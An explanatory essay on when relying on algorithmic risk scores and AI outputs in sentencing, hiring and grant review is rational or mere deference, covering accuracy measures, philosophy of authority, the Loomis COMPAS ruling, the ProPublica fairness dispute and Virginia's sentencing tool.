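# AI in sentencing, hiring and scientific research: rational reliance or deference to authority?

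## When it is rational to follow a machine, and when it is mere deference

Many courts, employers and research bodies now consult software before making decisions about people and their work. A judge setting bail may find a score in the file that estimates how likely the defendant is to reoffend. A recruiter may open a list of applicants that software has already sorted. An official reviewing research grants may paste a project summary into ChatGPT and read the response. Since the late 1920s, criminal justice officials have used statistics to judge how risky a person is, according to the legal analysis *How do 'technical' design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools* (Yeung and Harkens, 2023).

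Rational reliance means following a machine's output because there is evidence that this improves decisions in the task at hand, and stopping when the evidence changes. Deference means letting the output replace one's own weighing of the case. The two can coincide, and philosophers have written a good deal about when they do. But it helps to start with what the machines produce and how anyone could know that it is right.

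### Scores, rankings and text

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date, based on recorded facts such as age and past convictions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in courts, found that the instruments in use mostly rely on classical statistics rather than machine learning. Typically, each recorded fact carries a weight, the weights are added up, and the total falls into a band such as "low" or "high". A recommendation goes further than a score and names an action (release, reject, fund), so someone must first have decided which scores lead to which action.

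Hiring software often ranks applicants. An applicant's rank depends on who else applied, and an employer who reads only the top fifty files rejects everyone below without looking at their files, even though the software never recommended rejecting anyone.

A language model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers a prompt with text that has no error rate attached, and the answer can change for reasons unrelated to the case. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, notes that language models' answers to multiple-choice questions vary with the position of the options. The text also reads as if someone had thought about the matter. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that people do not usually treat calculators, maps or clocks as authorities, but many now treat chatbots that way, including for assessing job applications. The same paper discusses a washing machine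 that predicts when its cycle will end. Its owner soon learns how far to trust the display, but an official who reads a single fluent paragraph about a grant gets no such feedback.

### Four measures of being right

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that turn out correct, can mislead badly. If fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is useless but still right more than 95% of the time, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out.

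The false positive rate is the share of people the tool flagged among those who would not have done the predicted thing. If 80 released defendants stay out of trouble and the tool had marked 20 of them as high risk, the rate is 25%.

A tool is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If it assigns a 30% risk of reoffending to each of 100 people, about 30 of them should go on to reoffend. Very few validation studies of criminal justice tools report calibration.

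AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a tool ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If a tool has an AUC of 0.70, and each defendant who reoffended is randomly paired with one who did not, the reoffender will have the higher score in about 70 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise two systematic reviews, which report AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, and 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing tools in studies with more than 500 people. The scores therefore contain real information about risk, but they rank the wrong person higher in roughly a third of pairs.

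AUC has the advantage of not depending on a cut-off. The false positive rate does depend on one: if the "high risk" band starts at a 20% chance of reoffending instead of 45%, more harmless people land in it and fewer dangerous ones escape it. No statistic settles where the band should start, because the answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. (Nor can one tool satisfy every measure of fairness when groups reoffend at different rates, which is the root of the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score.)

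All these measures also depend on a record of what happened. Researchers mostly measure reoffending by rearrest or a new conviction, so the figures omit unreported crimes and vary with the intensity of policing. Data on missed court dates are more reliable. The problem is worse outside the criminal courts, where it is far from obvious what would count as the correct ranking of 300 applicants or the correct verdict on a history project.

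### When an override pays

An override is a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. Whether overrides help is partly a matter of arithmetic.

Overriding a tool's yes/no answers improves accuracy only when the person is right in more than half of the overridden cases. Suppose a tool is right in 75 of 100 cases, and a judge follows it in 80 and does the opposite in 20. In each of those 20 cases, either she or the tool is right. If she is right in 8, she gains 8 correct decisions and loses 12, so accuracy falls from 75% to 71%. If she is right in 13, she gains 13 and loses 7, and accuracy rises to 81%. In general, if *k* of *n* overrides are right, the number of correct decisions changes by 2*k* − *n*.

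That test is harder than it sounds, because the tool is wrong in only 25 of the 100 cases. A judge who chose her 20 overrides at random would be right in about 5 of them and would lower accuracy to about 65%. To improve accuracy, she has to choose cases in which the tool is wrong more than half the time.

The sum treats all errors alike, but a judge may have reasons not to. Suppose she thinks that jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble is three times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends. Then overriding "detain" with "release" is worthwhile if she is right in more than a quarter of those cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi interpret part of the difference between strict and lenient judges as a preference for one kind of error over the other. A poor override record is therefore weak evidence of irrationality unless we know which errors the judge was trying to avoid.

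A judge might outperform a prediction tool because she has access to everything in its inputs and also to things nobody recorded, such as remorse. But she also sees a lot of irrelevant material, and she gets tired. To test whether judges do better overall, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' bail decisions with the predictions of a machine-learning model in 2018. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, the judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48% risk, and they gave the current charge too much weight, often releasing high-risk people who faced a minor one. In simulation, the model could cut either the crime rate by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. "Crime" here mostly meant missed court dates, and simulated results might not hold in a real courtroom. Still, this is roughly the kind of evidence that supports reliance, because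 it includes a stated task, a known outcome and a comparison with the people who would otherwise decide.

Real overrides are also hard to check because of what researchers call the selective labels problem. Courts can observe only what released defendants do. When a judge jails someone against a recommendation to release, no one can find out what that person would have done if released, and so whether the judge was right. The same problem arises with rejected applicants and cancelled projects.

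### Raz, Zagzebski and the case for adding reasons

Philosophers call a source an authority when people take its word without redoing the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act, from theoretical ones, whose judgements are reasons to believe. A doctor giving a diagnosis is a theoretical authority. On this distinction, a risk score bears on what a judge should believe, while a recommendation bears on what she should do.

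In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that subjecting one's will to an authority is justified when people would act better on the reasons they already have by treating its directives as binding than by working things out themselves. On this "service conception", an authority has to serve the people who follow it. Raz adds that a directive replaces some of the follower's reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. For example, a hiker who trusts a guide about an avalanche slope does not average the guide's "no" with her own hunch about the snow.

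According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this sort of authority covers only the people who would do better by following it, and only the directives that help them. In court, this implies that an inexperienced magistrate might be right to obey a tool that has little to offer a very good one.

Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from action to belief. She holds that the fact that an authority believes something is a reason for me to believe it that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", a thesis that McMyler (2014) quotes and partly disputes in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*. The main argument for it is the authority's track record. Suppose the tool is right in 75 cases of 100, the judge alone is right in 60, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 45 cases, and the tool will be right in 30 of those. If the judge overrules the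 tool in some of the 45 without being able to tell when it is wrong, she loses, on average, two correct decisions for each one she gains.

Critics reply that people should give the authority's word a lot of weight but consider it alongside their own reasons. In the same example, suppose that in 10 of the 45 disagreements the judge knows a relevant fact that was missing from the tool's data, and that she is right in 8 of those 10. If she overrides the tool only in those 10 cases, accuracy rises from 75 to 81 percent. On a strict reading of the replacement thesis, she would have to set aside what she knows in those cases.

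Lange defends the additive view for AI and thinks the objections to replacement grow stronger when the authority is a machine. Users may assume that a successful system has already taken their own reasons into account. Its output carries no sign of hesitation that would alert them to a mistake. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict ends up with no reasons at all. In Lange's proposal, users should defer by default to a system of proven reliability, and hold back in four situations:

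- the question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or machine disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

When none of these applies, the user simply defers. Lange's view is therefore closer to Raz's than it first appears. An old objection to replacement is that people cannot know when to break a rule without examining every case, which is the work a rule should spare them. Raz answered that they should watch for clear cases and not examine the rest. Lange's four situations look a lot like a list of clear cases, although the last requires the user to keep thinking about the case in front of her.

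So rational use and authority do not exclude each other. A judge who signs what the tool recommends may be acting sensibly if someone has tested it on similar defendants and she watches for exceptions. If nobody has tested it, signing is unquestioned deference, even if the tool later turns out to be excellent. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani focuses on a related requirement in Raz's theory, that followers must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate. Placani thinks this requirement creates problems for Raz's account of authority in general, and it certainly creates problems for a judge whose score comes from a vendor that publishes little about how the tool works.

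People may also turn to machines for reasons unrelated to the machines' record. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) describes "deferred trust", in which someone who finds human advisers biased or unreliable shifts trust to a language model that seems more competent or neutral. The doubts about humans may be sound, but comparing the two also requires evidence about the model.

### Whether a machine can be an authority at all

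Philosophers have recently disagreed about what makes something an authority. Lange borrows Christoph Jäger's definition, on which an authority is roughly someone I correctly believe to be able and prepared to help me reach the truth in some field, because they are in a much better position to know it. If superior reliability is enough, a machine could qualify, and Rico Hauswald has written of "artificial epistemic authorities".

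*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that high accuracy does not make a system an expert, because expertise requires understanding, but that a person who successfully makes such a system her own can form a kind of hybrid with it that is both expert and authority. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, opposes Hauswald on different grounds, arguing that language models cannot be authorities because they cannot take responsibility. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, respond to another critic of the comparison between AI and experts. They argue that the comparison only has to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, and that one system may be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

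The philosopher Duede raises a doubt that matters more for practice, arguing that neither the general success of deep learning in science nor a particular model's past performance is enough to justify belief in the model's reliability. The "75 of 100" in the example above describes old cases, so anyone relying on it still needs a reason to think that the next case resembles them. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that science also has a wider problem, because the widely accepted account of scientific knowledge rests on networks of trust, and tools whose workings no person can fully grasp are hard to fit into it.

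Lange, one of the writers more open to treating AI as an authority, concludes that few current systems would easily qualify. They would need sustained accuracy in their field, continuing checks and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. Narrow medical-imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation come close.

Even a very accurate system would lack a judge's authority. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz's test supplies the wrong kind of reason for authority. Elsewhere he gives the example of a financial adviser whose client is likely to do better by following instructions. The client may be foolish to ignore them, but she does not have to answer to the adviser for it. Yeung and Harkens similarly distinguish doctors and engineers, whose authority rests mainly on expertise, from criminal justice officials, who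 get theirs from the public through law, along with duties of due process. A tool's AUC does little to explain to a defendant why he is in jail.

### Misplaced trust and misplaced blame

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. The opposite failing is "algorithm aversion", the distrust of algorithms after seeing them err. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after experiments in which people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to bet on it, even when they had also watched it beat a human forecaster.

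The rate of agreement alone doesn't show either failing. A recruiter who agrees with the software nine times in ten may be trusting it too much or too little, depending on what happens in the tenth case and on how good the software is. In the laboratory studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, advice moved people surprisingly little. In one study, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases. In another, people who saw the algorithm's advice predicted better than those who did not, but still worse than the algorithm alone. The reviewers find no sign so far that judges over-rely on risk scores. Their evidence is overwhelmingly American, covers few tools and leaves out text from language models, so it would be rash to apply the finding to a grant office that uses a chatbot.

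Two other patterns are easy to confuse with these. Officials may ignore an output without ever having weighed its merits. Or they may have already made up their minds and use the output as justification, quoting it only when it agrees with them. That can look like deference from outside, but the output has changed only how they document the decision.

There is an accountability gap when a decision harms someone and no person or institution has to explain it, correct it or bear its consequences. Software makes such gaps easier to create because it hides human choices behind what Yeung and Harkens describe as a veneer of "mechanical objectivity". For example, a developer may have chosen the cut-off for "high risk" years earlier, and a judge may mistake it for a finding.

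Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. The same can happen with human oversight, the legal or organisational requirement that a person review an output and be able to reject it. A reviewer who has thirty seconds per file and cannot see the inputs has little chance of catching errors, but the organisation can still blame them when something goes wrong.

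Four questions help to tell these situations apart, in a bail hearing as much as in a grant review:

1. Did anyone know how accurate the tool was in this task before using it? A figure for another outcome or another population is a weak substitute.
2. Do people override the output, and do their overrides help? An override rate alone answers only half of this.
3. Can the affected person see the output and contest it? He may be the only one who knows that a recorded fact is false.
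4. Who must give reasons for the decision? "The computer recommended it" explains where a decision came from, and a person with the power to change it still has to defend it.

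## COMPAS risk scores and the sentencing of Eric Loomis

In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided whether a judge may consult a risk score when neither the judge nor the defendant can see how the software produced it. The score came from COMPAS, a commercial product and one of the most widely used risk tools in the United States. Seven weeks earlier, journalists had published an analysis that accused the same product of bias against black defendants. Both disputes, the first over fair procedure and the second over error rates, involved disagreement about what a high score is evidence of.

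### From questionnaire to score

Equivant, formerly Northpointe, sells COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Its first customers were corrections departments, which wanted to sort offenders into risk groups to budget for supervision and match them to programmes. That history comes from the defence's expert witness, the psychologist David Thompson, whose testimony Rosenberg (2015) set out in Loomis's appeal brief, *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*.

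The software uses answers to 137 questions, which defendants provide or officials copy from criminal records. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives two examples: whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail or prison, and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. Other questions are about his school grades and how hard he finds it to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage. The software scores each kind of risk from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

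These numbers are deciles, so they rank a defendant against a comparison group. A 9 places him in the second-highest tenth of that group. It doesn't mean he has a 90% chance of reoffending, and Rosenberg complained that COMPAS attaches no percentage to its scores. The score also depends on the comparison group, so the same man could score a 9 in one population and a 7 in another.

Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret. According to the company's guide for practitioners, the risk scores depend largely on criminal history, with limited use of factors that can change, such as criminal associates and drug use. Thompson testified that the bars for general and violent reoffending depend on only three facts: age at first offence, current age and criminal history. Northpointe told ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, that its formula includes education and employment. These accounts differ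 slightly, and nobody outside the company can say which is right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that researchers who tried to reconstruct the formula found something close to a simple weighted sum, so the secret is probably just a list of weights. Race is not an input, but age is, and black defendants in American criminal data tend to be younger than white ones.

### The sentencing hearing

In February 2013 someone fired a gun from a car in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis was the driver and charged him with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety and possession of a firearm by a felon. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", which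 in Wisconsin lets the judge consider dismissed charges at sentencing.

A corrections agent prepared a presentence report and attached Loomis's COMPAS results, which put him at high risk on all three scales (pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending). The report also included a notice from the Department of Corrections that risk scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.

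At the hearing, the prosecutor cited the scores as a factor in choosing the sentence. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He said he was ruling out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision, and the risk assessment tools. Horne sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of extended supervision. The maximum was seventeen and a half years.

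Horne had used the score for a purpose that the notice in his file excluded. He doesn't seem to have been careless, since he explained at a later hearing that judges "consistently get training" to use COMPAS when they choose between prison and community supervision.

### What the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Thompson testified that judges know very little about how COMPAS arrives at a score, and may not know whether it compares a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The state called no witnesses. Horne denied the request, saying he had used the score only to corroborate his other findings and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it.

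On appeal, Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways. The court unanimously rejected all three arguments. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley explained why in the majority opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016).

Defendants in Wisconsin have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and Loomis said he could not check the accuracy of a score without knowing the weights. Bradley replied that Loomis had the same document as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including his twelve arrests, and he could have corrected any wrong answers.

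Loomis also claimed a right to an individualized sentence, and said that by using COMPAS the judge had punished him for resembling other people. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score had decided the sentence. Bradley wrote that the score, as one factor among several, gave the judge more information.

Loomis's last complaint was that COMPAS takes gender into account. He thought the software treated being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it compared each offender with others of the same sex. Bradley held that a tool that ignored gender would misjudge both men and women, because men reoffend more often. She also held that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

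The court did impose limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may use them in assessing whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but not as the deciding factor, and they must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must also list these limits and carry five written cautions:

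- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- The scores compare defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and the tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
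- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

It is hard to see how a judge could follow the court's limits in a case like this one. The court allowed the score to inform whether an offender could be supervised safely in the community, but not whether he should go to prison. A judge who concludes that an offender cannot be supervised safely will normally send him to prison, so Horne was deciding both questions when he ruled out probation.

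Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, by which she meant depend on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also admitted that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked but got few answers, and the majority had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief. The vendor's account of the ruling, Equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, is subtitled "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing".

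### Would the sentence have been the same?

The court relied heavily on Horne's statement that the score made no difference, and found that he had given it "little or no weight". If so, it is puzzling that he listed the score among his reasons for ruling out probation. If the score did make a difference, Loomis needed some way to contest it, but he could contest only the inputs. He had no way to find out, for example, whether the formula gave enormous weight to his age at first arrest, so he could not argue that this was misleading in his case.

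The best defence of Horne is probably that corroboration is a legitimate use of evidence, since a second opinion that agrees with the first can make a judge more confident without changing his decision. But the two opinions have to be independent, and COMPAS draws largely on criminal history, which Horne had already counted against Loomis. Some of the agreement may have come from counting the same arrests twice. Nobody could tell how much, because that depends on COMPAS's undisclosed weights.

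The court's conclusion also has some support. Loomis's lawyer conceded at oral argument that he would not have challenged this sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. Horne also had a strong reason to be severe apart from COMPAS, since he believed that Loomis was in the car during the shooting. The sentence would quite plausibly have been the same without the risk scores.

Still, the only direct evidence for this was Horne's own statement, made about seventeen months after he imposed the sentence being challenged. Rosenberg pointed to *State v. Travis*, a 2013 decision in which the same court held that a judge's later denial does not settle whether he relied on inaccurate information. In *Travis* the judge was clearly wrong to think a mandatory minimum sentence applied, whereas nobody had shown that Loomis's score was wrong. But that was hard to show, in large part because the way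 the score was calculated was a trade secret. According to Rosenberg, the intermediate appeals court had concluded that Horne did rely on the score, and the state had stopped arguing otherwise.

In practice, a judge can safely cite a COMPAS score as long as he lists enough other reasons. A defendant who suspects that the score changed the sentence will then find it almost impossible to prove.

### Warnings about a formula that nobody can see

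*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) argues that the written cautions cannot make a judge give the score its proper weight. Proprietary software hides the reasons for its predictions, and without knowing those reasons, even a conscientious judge cannot tell how much a prediction should count.

This seems too strong as a general claim. A judge could sensibly weigh a score from a secret formula if someone had tested it on similar defendants and could tell her how many people with an 8 went on to reoffend. But a judge in Wisconsin had no such test. According to the cautions she received, the formula was secret and nobody had finished validating it locally. That is a good argument for giving the score no weight, yet the court expected her to give it some.

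The cautions also contain no numbers. A judge who reads that "some studies" raise questions about minority offenders doesn't know whether to adjust a score of 8, or by how much. She could not have found the answer in the research either. Reviewers for California's prison system reported in 2007 that there was no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. A 2010 validation study for the same prison system found COMPAS reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the conventional standard. A New York study found satisfactory accuracy. Bradley wrote that the court was in no position to judge the scientific reliability of this work. Trial judges, who now had to weigh it case by case, were hardly better able to judge it.

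Loomis's file already contained the notice against using scores to decide on imprisonment, but Horne still cited the score when he ruled out probation. Bradley took the notice as evidence that Horne knew the tool's limits. His use of the score despite the notice could equally be evidence that such notices have little effect, particularly on a judge who had been taught the opposite. Abrahamson's proposal would have gone further, because requiring judges to write about a tool's weaknesses would at least give an appeal court something to examine.

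### ProPublica's analysis and Northpointe's reply

The caution about minority offenders drew partly on work by ProPublica. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, collected the COMPAS scores that over 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, had received after an arrest in 2013 or 2014, and looked up which of them faced new charges within two years. They counted any score above 4, including those in the "medium" band, as a prediction of reoffending. Of the people flagged this way, 61% were arrested again. On the violence scale, only 20% of those flagged went on to commit a violent crime.

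The tool was wrong about equally often for black and white defendants, but the types of error differed. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a high score, while among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have a low score. After the journalists adjusted for criminal history, later offending, age and gender, black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a score that predicted a new crime.

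The article opens with two defendants. An 18-year-old black woman who had taken a child's bicycle scored 8, and a 41-year-old white man who had been caught shoplifting and had convictions for armed robbery scored 3. Two years later he was in prison for a new crime and she had no new charges. The error rates are much better evidence than this memorable pair, because any imperfect tool ranks some such pairs the wrong way round, and anyone looking for an example will find one.

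Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. Among people flagged as high risk, it said, about the same share of black and white defendants went on to reoffend, a property statisticians call predictive parity. Flores and other researchers found that COMPAS was also well calibrated across the two groups. If so, a judge can take a score of 8 to mean the same risk whatever the defendant's race.

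### How both sides could be right

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right. She proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool whose flags are equally reliable for both groups must have unequal error rates. Other researchers reached similar results around the same time.

For example, suppose 50 of the 100 people in Group A will reoffend, and 30 of the 100 people in Group B will. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

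| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 30 | 18 |
| Everyone flagged | 50 | 30 |
| Flagged by mistake | 20 | 12 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50 = 40% | 12 of 70 = 17% |

This tool is fair by Northpointe's standard, because flagged people in both groups have a 60% risk of reoffending. But it is unfair by ProPublica's standard, because people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in Group A than if they are in Group B. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more of its members. The same share of flags is mistaken in both groups, so Group A also has more mistaken flags, and these are spread over fewer people who would not reoffend.

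Chouldechova's general formula is

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR (false negative rate) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. For Group A, the formula gives 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6, or 40%. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must also differ.

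Equalizing the false positive rates creates a different inequality between the groups. Raising Group B's rate to 40% means flagging 28 of the 70 people who don't reoffend. Group B would then have 46 flagged people, of whom only 18 reoffend, so a flagged person's risk of reoffending would be 39% in Group B and 60% in Group A. Alternatively, the tool could flag far fewer people in Group A, lowering that group's false positive rate to 17% while 60% of those flagged still reoffend. It would then catch only about 26% of Group A's reoffenders, compared with 60% of Group B's. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool never flags anyone by mistake.

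In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal for both groups, the formula would give black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. ProPublica found a ratio closer to two, mostly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. Some critics thought ProPublica should have counted only scores above 7, but Chouldechova found a significant imbalance at that cut-off too.

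*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its two-year file had inflated the share of people who reoffended from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affects the share of flagged people who reoffend, the measure that Northpointe preferred. It has little effect on the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Chouldechova's 51% and 39% come from the same data and are probably too high as well, but her proof doesn't depend on them.

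The proof doesn't settle which measure of fairness should win. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The harm from a mistaken flag depends on what happens to people with high scores. If a flag adds two years to a sentence, harmless people serve an average of 9.6 extra months in Group A of the example and 4.1 in Group B. If a flag leads to a place on a treatment programme, a mistaken one does much less harm and may even help. The Wisconsin court's ban on using scores to set the length of a sentence therefore does more for fairness than the caution about minority offenders, provided that judges follow the ban.

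Policing affects the reoffending rates too. If the police arrest black residents more readily for the same conduct, that accounts for some of the difference between 51% and 39%, and neither ProPublica's measure nor Northpointe's would reveal it.

### Untrained volunteers and later reviews

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than ordinary people did. They recruited online volunteers with no training in criminal justice and showed them short descriptions of defendants from the Broward data. The volunteers were about as accurate as COMPAS.

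Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the volunteers' success was probably an artefact of the design. Participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right, which judges almost never do, and people did considerably worse in studies without such feedback. This objection looks weaker for the Broward cases. When *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment, volunteers were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

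A more serious objection is that the volunteers saw only a few clean, relevant facts. A judge also reads police reports and victim statements, and sees the defendant in person. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether judges can match COMPAS in court.

A simple statistical model in the repeat study reached 68% accuracy, slightly better than COMPAS. Abrahamson had already cited a 2014 study in which a model with just four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) did as well as COMPAS. If such a simple formula performs equally well, a court gains little accuracy in return for COMPAS's secrecy, and defendants lose the chance to challenge how it weighs each factor.

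None of these accuracy figures is impressive. If the corrected reoffending rate of 36.2% is right, predicting that no Broward County defendant would reoffend would be correct about 64% of the time, although that prediction would have an AUC of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

The disputes of 2016 to 2018 concerned one product and mostly one county, but later reviews are broader. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a 2022 review by Fazel and colleagues of nine sentencing tools, in which AUCs ranged from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82. The range of 0.57 to 0.75 mentioned earlier comes from the larger studies in that review. An older analysis of 68 studies from thirteen countries found average AUCs of 0.66 for general offending, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending. For COMPAS, Wisconsin's lawyers had cited a summary with values from 0.50 to 0.73.

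A 2021 review of eleven studies of pretrial tools found that the tools generally predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, although three studies reported worse predictions for defendants of colour. The review does not refute ProPublica, because the studies mostly used Northpointe's kind of measure, and Chouldechova proved that equal results on that measure are compatible with unequal false positive rates like those ProPublica found.

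Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence is too weak to establish which tools predict best or how they would perform outside the places where researchers tested them. They also find that the tools have at most modest effects on judges' decisions, including in the first randomised trial of a bail tool.

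## What sentencing judges in Virginia and Pennsylvania did with risk scores

The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis said that COMPAS had made no difference to the outcome, but nobody can check such a claim from a single case. Virginia allows a better test because its judges have seen risk tool results at felony sentencings since the early 2000s, and the state records every felony sentence. Pennsylvania introduced its own instrument in 2020, though one of the state's judges did not believe it was in use.

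### A box on the cover sheet

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, the state turned to risk assessment to avert a fiscal "collapse" of its prison system. It planned to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison to free space for violent ones. A new state body, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, built the tool and launched it statewide in July 2002.

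The economists Stevenson and Doleac (2019) explain in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that the commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to find out which recorded facts predicted a new felony conviction within three years. Each fact is worth a number of points, which a probation officer or prosecutor adds up on a worksheet. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more earlier spells in adult jail or prison add only nine. Gender, employment, marital status and recent arrests also count. The commission set the cutoff so that a quarter of offenders scored below it, and raised it by three points in 2004.

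The tool covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines suggest jail or prison. The judge gets a cover sheet showing the guideline range and, under it, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The box is ticked if the offender scored below the cutoff. The alternative is usually probation, or a shorter jail term for someone who would otherwise go to prison for more than a year. The score itself is further back in the worksheets, but they don't give the probability that the offender will commit another crime.

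Judges can ignore the tick without giving a reason. They must explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, and about 80% of their sentences comply. But the tick only adds a lighter option to the sentences that count as compliant, so a judge who gives the usual jail term to an offender recommended for the lighter option has also complied.

### What the box did to sentences

Offenders who score just below the cutoff are very similar to those who score just above it, but only those below it get a tick in the box. A difference in the two groups' average sentences therefore suggests that judges took the tick into account. Stevenson and Doleac found that in the tool's first two years, offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be sentenced to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Age, race and criminal record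 did not change sharply at the cutoff, so officials were probably not adjusting scores to get ticks for people they favoured.

Still, judges turned down most of the recommendations. They diverted only 44% of the offenders whose box had a tick. (Prosecutors deserve some of the credit or blame for this figure, because most felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and many plea deals fix the sentence.)

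The comparison at the cutoff can't show whether the tool reduced imprisonment overall. To test that, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible offenders with other felony offenders, before and after July 2002. They found no net change in the chance of incarceration or in sentence length. Judges had apparently taken an unticked box as a sign of risk and sentenced those offenders more harshly. For example, if 40 of every 100 offenders get a tick and serve three months less than before, and the other 60 serve two months more, every sentence changes but the total time served stays the same.

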